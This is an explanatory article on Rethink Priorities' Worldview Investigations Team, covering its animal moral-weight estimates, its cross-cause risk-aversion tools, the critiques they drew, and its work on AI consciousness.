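# Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team: moral weights, cross-cause tools and digital minds

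## The team, its purpose and the work it built on

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research organisation that advises donors, charities and policymakers on where money and effort do the most good. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford (then known as Peter Hurford) founded it in 2018. Rethink Priorities says it grew to more than 60 staff under their joint leadership. Davis now runs it alone. Most of its departments work within one field, such as global health or farmed animal welfare. The Worldview Investigations Team takes on questions that no single field can settle, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, or how a donor should treat a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Since 2024 it has also worked on whether AI systems could be conscious.

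The team launched formally in January 2023. Around that time, Rethink Priorities described the team's purpose as improving how the effective altruism movement spends its resources. Effective altruism is a community of donors and researchers who use evidence and explicit reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. Its money goes mainly to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Donors in the movement have usually split their money between these causes first and then looked for the best projects within each. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2026 that only 2% of the movement's work on priorities in the previous year went into comparing projects across causes. Rethink Priorities had a stake in the estimate, since it makes such comparisons and was launching a fund based on them, but the movement's funding bodies do mostly specialise in a single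 cause.

### The missing common unit

Suppose a donor has $10,000 and is choosing between malaria nets, a campaign to get egg-laying hens out of cages, and research on AI safety. In this invented example, the nets would avert 100 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and the campaign would give hens a total of 100,000 years of life outside cages. A DALY is a unit of health loss, and averting one is worth one year of healthy human life. Health economists designed the DALY for people, so to compare the nets with the campaign, the donor needs a number *w* for the worth of one cage-free hen-year in DALYs averted. The two gifts are equally good when 100,000 × *w* = 100, or *w* = 0.001. The donor should choose the campaign over the nets if *w* is higher than that, and the nets if it is lower.

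AI safety research needs a different kind of conversion, because it will probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The usual method is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people with an average of 30 healthy years left, preventing it is worth 240 billion DALYs. A gift that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion then has an expected value of 240 DALYs, which is more than the nets provide. If the gift lowers the chance by only one in ten billion, its expected value is 24 DALYs, which is less than the nets provide. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, and either guess gives a far larger number if the donor also counts the people who would have lived in later centuries.

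The donor may also be unsure of *w*. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. If the donor has a credence of one half that *w* is 0.01 and one half that it is zero, the expected value of *w* is 0.005, and the campaign is worth 500 DALYs. It now ranks first of the three, although the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that it achieves nothing of value. One of the questions the team set out to model is whether a donor should accept that gamble.

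In practice almost every input is uncertain in this way, including how many hens the campaign reaches and how long companies keep their promises. Monte Carlo simulation handles all of these inputs at once. The modeller gives each input a range of possible values and a probability for each value. A computer draws one value from every range, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times. A donor can then see the spread of results, including the average and how often the project fails.

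In a public question session in August 2024, a reader questioned whether the team should be building such models at all. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019) that we have no compelling decision theory that takes our uncertainty about the far future seriously and still supports the movement's usual conclusions about causes. The reader inferred that donors might as well fund projects at random. Rethink Priorities conceded that it had no compelling account of where Mogensen goes wrong, and admitted some hesitation about putting exact probability distributions on radical uncertainty. It defended the practice on pragmatic grounds, since the alternative was to give up calculating relative expected values, but this defence does not show that the models' outputs are close to the truth.

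A better defence is that donors who refuse to model still rely on unstated weights and probabilities. Rethink Priorities sees little reason to think that these implicit models are any better than explicit ones. Once two people have written down their assumptions, they can at least find out which disagreement leads to their different recommendations. The team also favours tractable questions when it chooses projects. It starts with a decision that a donor faces and studies a narrow version of the philosophical problem behind it. One member wrote in 2024 that they had become more comfortable with provisional answers to deep questions, whereas academic philosophy rewards only answers that the author can fully defend.

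### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

A conversion factor for hens' welfare assumes that hens have welfare. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) call a system conscious if it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system. They wrote this definition with AI in mind, but it applies equally to animals. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a person does and a car does not.

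The claim that conscious or sentient beings have moral status is a moral one, and no measurement can establish it. When Rethink Priorities explained its early work on invertebrates, it treated sentience as necessary for moral status, so donors would be right to ignore insects if insects are not sentient. Shiller and colleagues draw a looser connection. They think a conscious system is likely to deserve moral consideration, either because consciousness contributes to having a welfare or because it tends to accompany other capacities that ground such consideration. They warn that people may harm a conscious system by using it as a mere tool if they wrongly deny that it is conscious, and may spend what they owe to humans and animals on a system they wrongly believe is conscious.

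### The people and the money

Rethink Priorities set up the team because of its work on the Moral Weight Project, whose main research ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The project estimated how much welfare different animals are capable of and developed a way to use those estimates in cost-effectiveness calculations. Bob Fischer, a Texas State University philosopher who works on the ethics of how we treat animals, had joined Rethink Priorities in 2021. He ran the project and became the new team's first leader.

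Rethink Priorities introduced the other members a few months after the launch. Derek Shiller has a doctorate in philosophy and had written on consciousness and metaethics. He had also been lead web developer at The Humane League, an animal charity, which is useful experience for a team that publishes much of its work as interactive tools. He is first author of the paper on the Digital Consciousness Model, the team's model of the evidence on whether AI systems are conscious. Hayley Clatterbuck, the paper's corresponding author, is a philosopher who has published on probability, evolutionary biology and animal minds. She has since resigned an associate professorship at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Laura Duffy, the paper's second author, is a statistician by training and joined the team while working as a research coordinator for Davis.

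Arvo Muñoz Morán had a background in mathematics, philosophy and economics. His Rethink Priorities staff profile lists two of the team's tools for donors, one for building a portfolio of gifts and one for making decisions when moral views conflict. The economist David Bernard was also among the first members, and the programmers Chase Carter and Agustín Covarrubias joined to speed up the release of the first cross-cause model. David Moss was on the team by August 2024. By November 2025 Rethink Priorities listed him as both Director of Worldview Investigations and Principal Research Director of the whole organisation.

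The leadership has since shifted again. Rethink Priorities' staff page of April 2026 listed Moss under only the broader of his two titles. Clatterbuck had become Senior Research Manager, and Fischer, Shiller, Muñoz Morán and Duffy were Senior Researchers. These titles suggest that Clatterbuck manages the group day to day, but they do not show who leads it in late 2026.

The team is a small operation. In a review of 2025, Davis put the year's spending on worldview investigations at about $825,000, roughly a seventh of the $5.75 million total for the areas in the same budget. At the end of September 2025 the team held $445,000, enough for six to seven months at that rate. Davis wrote that the team could make good use of up to $2 million more through the end of 2026, including $825,000 for comparisons across causes and $130,000 for work on the policy and social implications of digital consciousness.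 Most donors to Rethink Priorities restrict their money to particular projects, but both the Moral Weight Project and the early work on digital consciousness began with unrestricted gifts.

Coefficient Giving, the Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund have all made grants to Rethink Priorities as a whole. Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell have also paid it for research. Rethink Priorities disclosed these ties when it launched its own fund in May 2026, along with the fact that one of its staff advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in decisions on grants to Rethink Priorities. For the team itself, Longterm Wiki's database entry *Grant* (2026) records $166,000 in 2025 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although the database's own check rates the entry as only a partial match with its source.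 These ties matter because the team compares causes that its funders have already chosen to support.

The AI developer OpenAI has also paid for some of the research, through a grant for three papers on how an AI agent's attitude to risk should relate to its user's. A draft website from October 2025 lists these papers and work on digital consciousness as the output of a Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative, with Muñoz Morán, Shiller and Clatterbuck as its senior researchers. This appears to be an earlier name for the AI Cognition Initiative, which Davis announced in November 2025 and under which the Digital Consciousness Model paper came out in January 2026. The AI Cognition Initiative says its task is to continue and extend research that Rethink Priorities had already begun. It studies AI systems both as agents that make decisions and as possible holders of moral status.

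The AI Cognition Initiative has its own name and donation page but remains part of the team's department. Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* (2026), a job advertisement with a June deadline, places the post under Worldview Investigations. The new researcher was to run experiments on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find out how they form preferences, whether they can report on their own internal states and how they take on a persona. The team began with philosophers reading studies of animals, so running its own experiments is a considerable change.

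### Earlier estimates of animal minds

Rethink Priorities began reviewing animal studies in its first years. Invertebrates far outnumber vertebrates, but donors to animal causes spend almost nothing on them. Rethink Priorities therefore listed observable traits that might indicate sentience and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each group of animals. Under this approach, a species with enough of the traits probably deserves more attention from donors than it has received. But two sentient species can differ greatly in how much suffering or pleasure they can feel, and donors cannot use the list to tell how large that difference is.

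Luke Muehlhauser had faced the same difficulty while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, he examined which beings have moral status, using consciousness as the main test. He found no theory of consciousness convincing enough to apply directly. Instead, he compiled a long table of features that might indicate consciousness, looked at which animals have them, and then gave his own probabilities, which were above one half for chickens and trout and well below it for fruit flies. He reached these by overall judgement, without a formula connecting the table to the numbers, so a reader who disagreed about one feature could not work out how much the probabilities should change.

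The report also left open how much a conscious animal counts. In a 2018 follow-up essay, *Preliminary Thoughts on Moral Weight*, Muehlhauser suggested that the answer might depend on how fast an animal's experience runs, how unified it is and how intense its pleasant and unpleasant parts are. He also guessed at the moral weights of several species, assuming they have moral status at all. The ranges spanned several orders of magnitude, and at the upper end a chicken counted for more than a human. Muehlhauser offered the numbers to illustrate his own uncertainty, and a donor could do little with them.

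In a series of five posts in 2020, Jason Schukraft, then at Rethink Priorities, distinguished two reasons why helping one animal might be worth more than helping another. The first animal might have a greater capacity for welfare, meaning that its life can go better or worse than the other's can. Or its welfare might count for more, unit for unit, because it has a higher moral status. Unitarians reject the second reason and hold that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A unitarian can still rank a human above a shrimp, but only by arguing that the human has more welfare at stake. Much of the dispute then becomes a question about animals' capacities, which biology can help answer. Schukraft proposed breaking capacity for welfare into its components and looking for measurable proxies for each.

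Schukraft examined one component, the rate of subjective experience, in detail. If a bird's experience runs faster than ours, an hour of pain contains more felt pain for the bird than for a human. The most promising proxy was the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. It is around 60 flashes a second for humans and above 100 for some birds. This frequency measures how finely the visual system divides up time, which an eye could do quickly without experience as a whole running faster. That is a problem for using it as a multiplier, even though figures exist for many species. Schukraft thought the two might be connected, but that the evidence was too thin to rely on.

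The series ended without a figure for any species. It also offered no method for combining flicker-fusion rates with evidence about learning, pain behaviour or brain structure. These measures vary independently and come in different units. Fischer's Moral Weight Project began work on both problems in 2021.

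## How the Moral Weight Project compares animal and human welfare

The Moral Weight Project used Schukraft's scattered measures to estimate a single quantity, the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a time. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* gives the example of a pig, whose welfare might be highest in full health on a farm sanctuary and lowest during a botched slaughter. The project expresses each species' range as a fraction of the human one.

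Capacity for welfare is the welfare range multiplied by lifespan. An animal that has half the human range and lives for 10 years has 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.0625 of the capacity of a person who lives for 80. A range of one third for chickens means that the best and worst feelings a chicken can have are about a third as intense as a person's. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because capacity also depends on lifespan. Donors usually compare a year of reduced suffering with a year of human life, so they need only the range.

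### The assumptions and a worked example

Bob Fischer's team assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so an animal's welfare range depends only on how intense those experiences can be. It also assumed unitarianism, so a hen's welfare isn't discounted because of her species. Together, these assumptions let the welfare range serve as a moral weight, the factor that converts an animal's welfare into human units. For simplicity, the team also assumed symmetry, meaning that an individual's worst state is as far below the neutral point as its best state is above it. The "best" human state is the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is well short of ecstasy. The team chose that level so that a year of it matches one DALY.

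In an illustration with made-up inputs, Rethink Priorities sets the human welfare range at −50 to 50 and a chicken's at a tenth of that, −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way, at −1.25. Moving a hen out of a conventional cage therefore gains her 1.25 units per year. A DALY equals 50 units, the positive half of the human range, so the move averts 1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs per chicken per year. Rethink Priorities misprints the product of 10% and 25% as 2.25% instead of 2.5%, but its total is correct. The result is 25 times the break-even point of 0.001 DALYs per hen-year for the donor choosing between malaria nets and hens.

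The symmetry assumption doesn't affect the welfare range itself, but it can change the number of DALYs. To show this, Rethink Priorities supposes that human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and chicken welfare from −9 to 1, and calculates a gain of 0.225 DALYs, which is ten times too high. A quarter of 9 is 2.25, and a DALY is now worth 100 units, so the gain is 0.0225 DALYs, slightly less than before. A skew matters more if only chickens have it. If human welfare instead runs from −50 to 50, the gain is 0.045 DALYs.

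### From traits to a welfare range

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, and animals cannot describe theirs. The team therefore started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may represent information that matters for survival, provide a common currency for decisions (so that an animal can weigh hunger against danger), or help animals learn. Under any of these theories, an animal's feelings might vary with how it represents the world, how complex its decisions are and how rich its emotional life is. The team looked for traits that indicate such differences, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning (the ability to stop a rewarded behaviour and switch to another).

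Specialists then searched the literature for over 90 traits in 11 kinds of farmed animal: pigs, chickens, octopuses, two fish (carp and salmon), three crustaceans (shrimp, crabs and crayfish) and three insects (bees, silkworms and black soldier flies). They graded each trait in each species as likely no, lean no, unknown, lean yes or likely yes. Grading took some judgement. For example, bees at first received a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no" for transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. Rethink Priorities found that researchers had held the two animals to different standards, and changed the pigs' grade to "lean yes". People who had not worked on a species' original review spot-checked 15% of its traits. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes", but changed no grade from positive to negative or from negative to positive.

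In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains how the team used Monte Carlo simulation to turn the grades into numbers. For a trait graded "likely yes", the computer draws a probability between 0.75 and 1, then uses it to decide whether the animal has the trait in that run. Unknown traits count as absent. The computer adds up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team was most confident about, and divides the animal's score by the human score, which assumes that humans have every trait. The computer repeats this 10,000 times for each model.

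The models differ in how they convert the sum into a welfare range. If an animal has 60% of the human sum, simple addition gives it a welfare range of 0.6, while a model that cubes both sums gives 0.6³ = 0.216. Another model divides traits related to feeling by traits related to thinking, which can give an animal a higher welfare range than a human. Duffy gave eight such models equal weight and added a ninth that uses only neuron counts.

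The team built other models but left them out. It dropped the Equality Model because critics could accuse the team of biasing the results in favour of animals, and the Quantitative Model because too much data was missing. It left out the Grouped Proxy and JND (just noticeable difference) models because they needed assumptions beyond the project's own.

One of the two adjustments that followed was for the rate of experience. Schukraft had estimated a chance of about 70% that there are morally relevant differences in this rate, and about 40% that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks it. Multiplying these gives 28%. If an animal's flicker-fusion frequency is twice the human one, its welfare range is therefore multiplied by 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 = 1.28.

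The other adjustment multiplies the range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Duffy started with probabilities that three Rethink Priorities researchers had estimated in 2019, then adjusted them by comparing the animal's count of sentience indicators with the count for processes that sometimes run unconsciously in humans. The probability rises if the animal's count is higher and falls if it is lower. Duffy takes the fourth root of the ratio between the counts to keep the change small, but concedes that this exponent is somewhat arbitrary.

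### The estimates and the 2024 book

The table gives Rethink Priorities' published welfare ranges for six of the species, after both adjustments. The means and the probabilities of sentience come from Duffy, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones.

| Animal | Median | 5th–95th percentile | Mean | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.484 | 0.973 |
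| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.326 | 0.904 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 | 0.349 | 0.775 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 | 0.148 | 0.422 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 | 0.136 | 0.327 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 0.190 | 0.311 (borrowed from crabs) |

If cage-free housing still improves a hen's welfare by a quarter of her negative range, the median for chickens gives 0.083 DALYs per hen-year and the 5th percentile gives 0.0005. The donor with a break-even point of 0.001 would choose the hens at the median and the nets at the 5th percentile. But the low figure comes almost entirely from the neuron-count model. Without that model, Duffy's 5th percentile for chickens rises from 0.002 to 0.086, while the median rises only from 0.327 to 0.368. The percentiles also don't account for uncertainty about the method as a whole.

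A donor who maximises expected value should use the means, which for some species are very different from the medians. The mean for shrimp is six times the median because a few models give shrimp a very wide welfare range.

Many readers found it hard to accept that bees ranked above salmon. Rethink Priorities also finds this implausible, but it kept the ranking because the two distributions overlap heavily and it knew no principled way to change the scores. Much of the gap comes from the adjustment for sentience. Dividing each animal's median welfare range by its median probability of sentience roughly undoes the adjustment and gives about 0.17 for both. The 2019 estimates had not covered salmon, so Duffy gave salmon the starting probabilities for crabs.

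Rethink Priorities describes the numbers as placeholders but is more confident in some broader views. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a credence of 0.65 that humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another. It gives a credence of 0.6 that the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates.

Fischer (2024) revised the estimates in *Weighing animal welfare*, published by Oxford University Press. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic methodology is unchanged, but the mix of models is new. A simple additive model has 60% of the weight, a neurophysiological model 30%, and the reinstated Equality Model 10%. The mean welfare ranges are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for octopuses and shrimp, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The shrimp figure is almost nine times the old median but only about 1.4 times the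 old mean. Fischer has since said that the team endorses only the book's numbers.

No scholarly review of *Weighing Animal Welfare* seems to have appeared by December 2026. One chapter of the book disputes Tatjana Višak's argument that all species have the same capacity for welfare. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022), the philosopher Heather Browning had concluded that every available way of comparing species is imperfect, and that the choice of method should depend on the task. The book is similarly modest, and its contributors call their results tentative and a proof of concept.

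### Neuron counts and conscious subsystems

Several writers in the effective altruism movement had proposed weighting animals by their number of neurons. Humans have about 86 billion and chickens about 220 million, so a unit of human welfare would count 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* illustrates this with a choice between raising the welfare of ten people and that of 5,000 chickens by two points each. It gives the chickens 12.82 human-equivalent points and the people 20. But 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 is about 25.6, so the chickens' total gain is larger even with this weighting.

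The argument for using neuron counts is that more neurons might mean more intelligence, more intense experience, or more of the abilities that matter to welfare. Rethink Priorities disputes each of these claims. Intelligence also depends on how neurons connect and how fast they signal, and few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person can remember that a pain will soon end. The evidence on intensity is mixed, with some studies linking greater pain sensitivity to a thicker cortex in one region and others linking more pain to less brain volume. Bees have very few neurons but show flexible learning and play, so it makes more sense to test for an ability than to infer it from a neuron count. The team concluded that neuron counts should be one factor among many. These arguments are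 convincing against using neuron counts alone, but they do not show that one ninth is the right weight for them.

A related proposal would multiply the weight of humans because a large brain might contain many conscious subjects, most of which cannot report their experiences. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and the second is that such parts are also conscious inside a larger conscious system. If there is one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would hold about 400 subjects and a chicken brain one. Even a donor with a credence of 0.2 in each premise should then expect a human brain to hold about 17 subjects (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1).

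Fischer and colleagues decline to act on this. They think the premises are much less likely than that, because a group of neurons inside a brain rarely has the relations to the senses, behaviour and other mental states that standard functionalist theories require for consciousness. They add that anyone whose criteria for consciousness are loose enough to include parts of a brain should also take insects and mites more seriously, and these exist in vast numbers. They also argue that the best animal charities would beat the best human ones even after a 400-fold discount. This last argument relies on outside estimates, not all of which the three authors had checked, that put corporate campaigns for chickens thousands of times ahead if a year of chicken life counts as much as a year of human life.

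Luke Roelofs, who broadly accepts their conclusion, points out that the two cerebral hemispheres are a stronger case than small groups of neurons, because people who have lost one hemisphere show that the other can be conscious alone. In a companion post, Rethink Priorities reports its author's credence of up to 0.1 that a person whose hemispheres have been surgically separated contains several subjects, and of at most 0.025 that an octopus has one subject in its brain and one in each arm.

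### Nick Laing's critique and the replies

In 2024 Nick Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, listed four choices that had favoured animals: who was on the team, the assumption of hedonism, the small role of neuron counts, and the equal scoring of similar behaviour in animals and humans. He estimated that other choices could have made the medians 5 to 500 times lower, but did not call any of the four wrong.

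Laing could find nobody on the team who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight, and suggested including one or two sceptics. Fischer, who has acknowledged the risk of motivated reasoning, answered that anyone raising this objection needs some reason to think a different team would have found that chickens feel much less pain. But nobody has run the exercise with such a team. The spot checks tested how traits were graded, but bias could also affect which traits and models were chosen.

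Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* uses an imaginary man called Tortured Tim to estimate how much the assumption of hedonism matters. Suppose pleasure and pain give humans a welfare range from −50 to 50. Tim is in agony, at −50, but still has friends, knowledge and meaningful work. These goods surely don't lift him above the neutral point, so they add less than 50 to the range of 100, increasing it by a factor of at most 1.5. If torture has deprived him of half the goods a person can have, the full set could add 100, making the factor 2. Equally large non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, would raise it to 3. An animal capable of none of these goods or bads would keep a third of its estimated range, so Rethink Priorities says that dropping hedonism cuts the estimates by about two-thirds. To be cautious, it allows for a factor of ten.

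This argument depends on the symmetry assumption. Suppose that pain can take a person 50 below neutral, while pleasure alone can take them only 5 above it. Non-hedonic goods worth 50 would still leave Tim no better than neutral, but they would raise the top of the human range from 5 to 55. A DALY is worth the positive part of that range, so a year of healthy human life would count for 11 times as much while the hen's suffering stayed the same. Anyone who believes that love and achievement make up most of a good life can therefore reject the two-thirds limit.

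Laing objects that a pig that shows anxiety-like behaviour gets the same score for it as a human, although the human's anxiety may be more intense. Laing guessed that this could inflate the results up to tenfold. Rethink Priorities agrees that yes/no scoring is crude, and says the estimates could change significantly if, for example, reversal learning had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. Experimenters could count how many trials an animal needs to learn a reversal, but the team saw no way to grade something like parental care without a bias towards humans. This is why the team used yes/no scoring, but the resulting error remains and its size is unknown.

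The reviewers also found very few negative results, partly because researchers prefer to study traits they expect to find. Rethink Priorities concedes that a discount of 25% to 50% might be reasonable for this, but considers 90% excessive. Scoring every unknown trait as absent already lowers the estimates, especially for little-studied species, so part of the gap between pigs and salmon reflects how much each has been studied. It also means that salmon score higher on a trait when weak evidence suggests they lack it than when there is no evidence, because the simulation gives a trait rated "lean no" a 25% to 50% chance of being present and an unknown trait no chance.

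Fischer named other choices that had lowered the estimates for animals. The team gave animals no credit for senses that humans lack, such as detecting magnetic fields, and gave considerable weight to measures of the nervous system on which animals score very low. Laing doubted that any of these choices changed the estimates by more than a factor of two. Laing also showed that multiplying a species' share of the behavioural traits by its probability of sentience gives a figure close to the published median. The agreement among the eight trait-based models is therefore weak support for the estimates, since the models mostly reweight the same evidence.

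Fischer replied that the team could give neuron counts considerably more weight without much effect. This is true, but only because the team averages in human units. Without neuron counts, Duffy's mean for chickens is 0.368, and the chicken-to-human neuron ratio is about 0.0024, so neuron counts would need a weight of about 91% to cut the mean tenfold.

### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a donor thinks a chicken is equally likely to count as much as a human or 0.01 times as much. The average in human units is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.505. If the donor measures in chickens instead, a human counts for either 1 or 100, which averages 50.5, so a chicken is worth 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02 of a human. The donor's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of about 25. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about swapping envelopes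 of money.

This problem can affect the project's own models. Suppose the eight trait-based models are treated as a single model that gives chickens a value of 0.368 relative to humans, and neuron counts keep one ninth of the weight. Averaging in human units gives a chicken about 0.33 of a human's value. Averaging in chicken units makes a human worth 8/9 × 2.7 + 1/9 × 410, or about 48 chickens, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human. Giving neuron counts more weight, as Laing requests, would then matter a great deal.

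Michael St. Jules, a co-author of the work on conscious subsystems, has proposed keeping the value of human welfare constant across the possibilities while the chicken's varies, which gives 0.505 in the simple example. He reasons that people know from their own experience what pain and pleasure are like, and value welfare because of that experience, but do not know how closely a chicken's experience resembles it. St. Jules accepts that people may value several things in their own lives, such as pleasure and the satisfaction of considered preferences, with no fixed exchange rate between them. He still expects the results to favour animals fairly strongly.

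This is a good reason to use human units when the uncertainty is about the animal, but it helps less with conscious subsystems, where the uncertainty is also about the human. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their brain contains 399 other subjects, so a whole human is not a fixed unit. With a credence of 0.04 in those subjects, averaging in human units lowers a chicken's weight by only 4%, while averaging in chicken units divides it by 17. St. Jules's reasoning seems to favour the larger discount, because the experience that people know directly belongs to one subject rather than to the whole brain.

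## Tools for dividing money between causes, and how funders responded

A donor who has settled on a moral weight for chickens still has to decide how much risk to take. In October 2023 the Worldview Investigations Team published the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a set of reports on that decision. Rethink Priorities wanted to test the common beliefs among effective altruists that donors should maximise expected value and that doing so means putting existential risk ahead of everything else. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

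### Risk aversion and fanaticism

For a donor who maximises expected value, a larger payoff can always make up for a smaller probability. At the extreme, this leads to fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs any certain, modest good. In one of the sequence's examples, a stranger who claims magical powers offers you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet maximises expected value. The case for helping shrimp has a similar structure, since shrimp may feel nothing but there are trillions of them, as does the case for protecting the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

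Suppose a funder can either avert 1,000 DALYs for certain or take a 0.1% chance of averting 10 million. The gamble has an expected value of 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 DALYs, ten times the value of the safe option. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. One version squares the probability, which makes the gamble worth 0.001² × 10,000,000 = 10 DALYs, a hundredth of the value of the safe option.

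Squaring probabilities expresses strong risk aversion. Someone who does this would save 10 people for certain unless the alternative offered at least a 10% chance of saving 1,000, whereas a risk-neutral person would need only a 1% chance. Someone who would need a 3% chance could raise probabilities to the power of 1.313 instead. With that exponent, the gamble is worth about 1,150 DALYs, so it is still narrowly the better option.

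A gift's value also depends on what the donor wants to avoid. Some donors dislike the thought that their gift might achieve nothing or do harm, an attitude the team calls difference-making risk aversion. Others care most about avoiding the worst states of the world, whoever prevents them. Suppose a catastrophe would cause the 10 million DALYs and has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the gift would definitely prevent it. The first donor squares the 0.1% chance that the gift makes a difference, and so values it at 10 DALYs. The second donor squares the 99.9% chance of escaping catastrophe without the gift, which reduces it to about 99.8%. The catastrophe then gets about twice its true weight, so preventing it is worth 19,990 DALYs.

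The third attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are mostly guesswork. If the 0.1% could just as well be 0.001% or 1%, an ambiguity-averse donor gives extra weight to the less favourable estimates.

Duffy applied these attitudes to real and hypothetical projects in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*. Cage-free campaigns for hens did best overall. They averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation at almost every level of risk aversion, and appeared harmful only in the most extreme setting of one model. Hens are very likely to be sentient, and campaigns reach many of them per dollar. A hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds looked better to donors who fear the worst states of the world, and much worse to those who want to make a difference.

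Results for the existential-risk projects varied most. For a risk-neutral donor, these projects were five to a hundred times as cost-effective as the next-best option if their effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years, but roughly level with the hen campaigns if the effects lasted 100 to 1,000 years. Under the main difference-making model, a donor who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 would fund none of them. Because the riskier projects could backfire, even slight risk aversion of this kind made them worse than doing nothing.

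These rankings use welfare ranges close to the team's own, but the result for hens doesn't depend on the exact figure. Fischer told Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in the interview *Bob Fischer on comparing the welfare of humans, chickens, pigs, octopuses, bees*, that the hen campaigns still looked very good when Duffy tried a weight of about 3% for chickens instead of 30%.

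A reader of the sequence objected that risk aversion has strange consequences too. It can lead people to choose a stochastically dominated option, meaning that another option has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Rethink Priorities replied that it mainly wanted to explore what the alternatives imply and had not tried to defend them at length.

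Difference-making risk aversion can also lead donors to do far less good as a group when many of them share it. Suppose 10,000 donors face the invented choice and their gambles are independent. If they all choose the safe option, they avert 10 million DALYs in total. If they all gamble, ten succeed on average, and there is a 99.995% chance that at least one does, which is enough to match that total. The argument is weaker for existential risk, because projects that depend on the same few events tend to fail together.

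Some donors may reject maximisation. The CURVE sequence also considers contractualism, the theory that morality is about what we can justify to each person our actions affect. A contractualist donor should compare the strength of individual claims. The team concluded that contractualism favours the surest global health projects over existential-risk work and probably over most animal work.

### What existential-risk work assumes about the future

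Even a risk-neutral donor needs a forecast of how long humanity will last. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of one century. Now suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in each later one. Removing this century's risk would raise the average from 9,000 centuries to 10,000, so the same reduction in risk is worth a thousand times as much.

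The second scenario is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is unusually high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives this period. In one common form of the argument, safe and very capable AI would protect humanity from the other dangers. The team found that the argument needs many uncertain premises, and suggested that betting on all of them may amount to fanaticism. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) found that expected value depends most on how long a project's effects last and how much the future grows. Growth matters because a later century with more people adds more to the total.

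When the team counted only the next few generations, plausible existential-risk projects were competitive with animal charities and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. That is still a reasonable case for funding them, but any advantage is far smaller than the astronomical one their supporters often claim.

The team also used trials in development economics to measure how uncertainty grows over 1 to 20 years, and argued that donors should trust long-range estimates less. In a simple version, a donor who starts by expecting no effect multiplies a new estimate by *P* ÷ (*P* + *E*), where *P* is the variance of the donor's prior beliefs and *E* is the variance of the estimate's error. If both equal 1, the donor counts half of the estimate, and if *E* rises to 3, a quarter. An objection published alongside the outside review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* is that *P*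 should also grow with time. If both rise to 3, the donor still counts half. The trials cover at most 20 years, so they cannot show how either variance changes over thousands of years.

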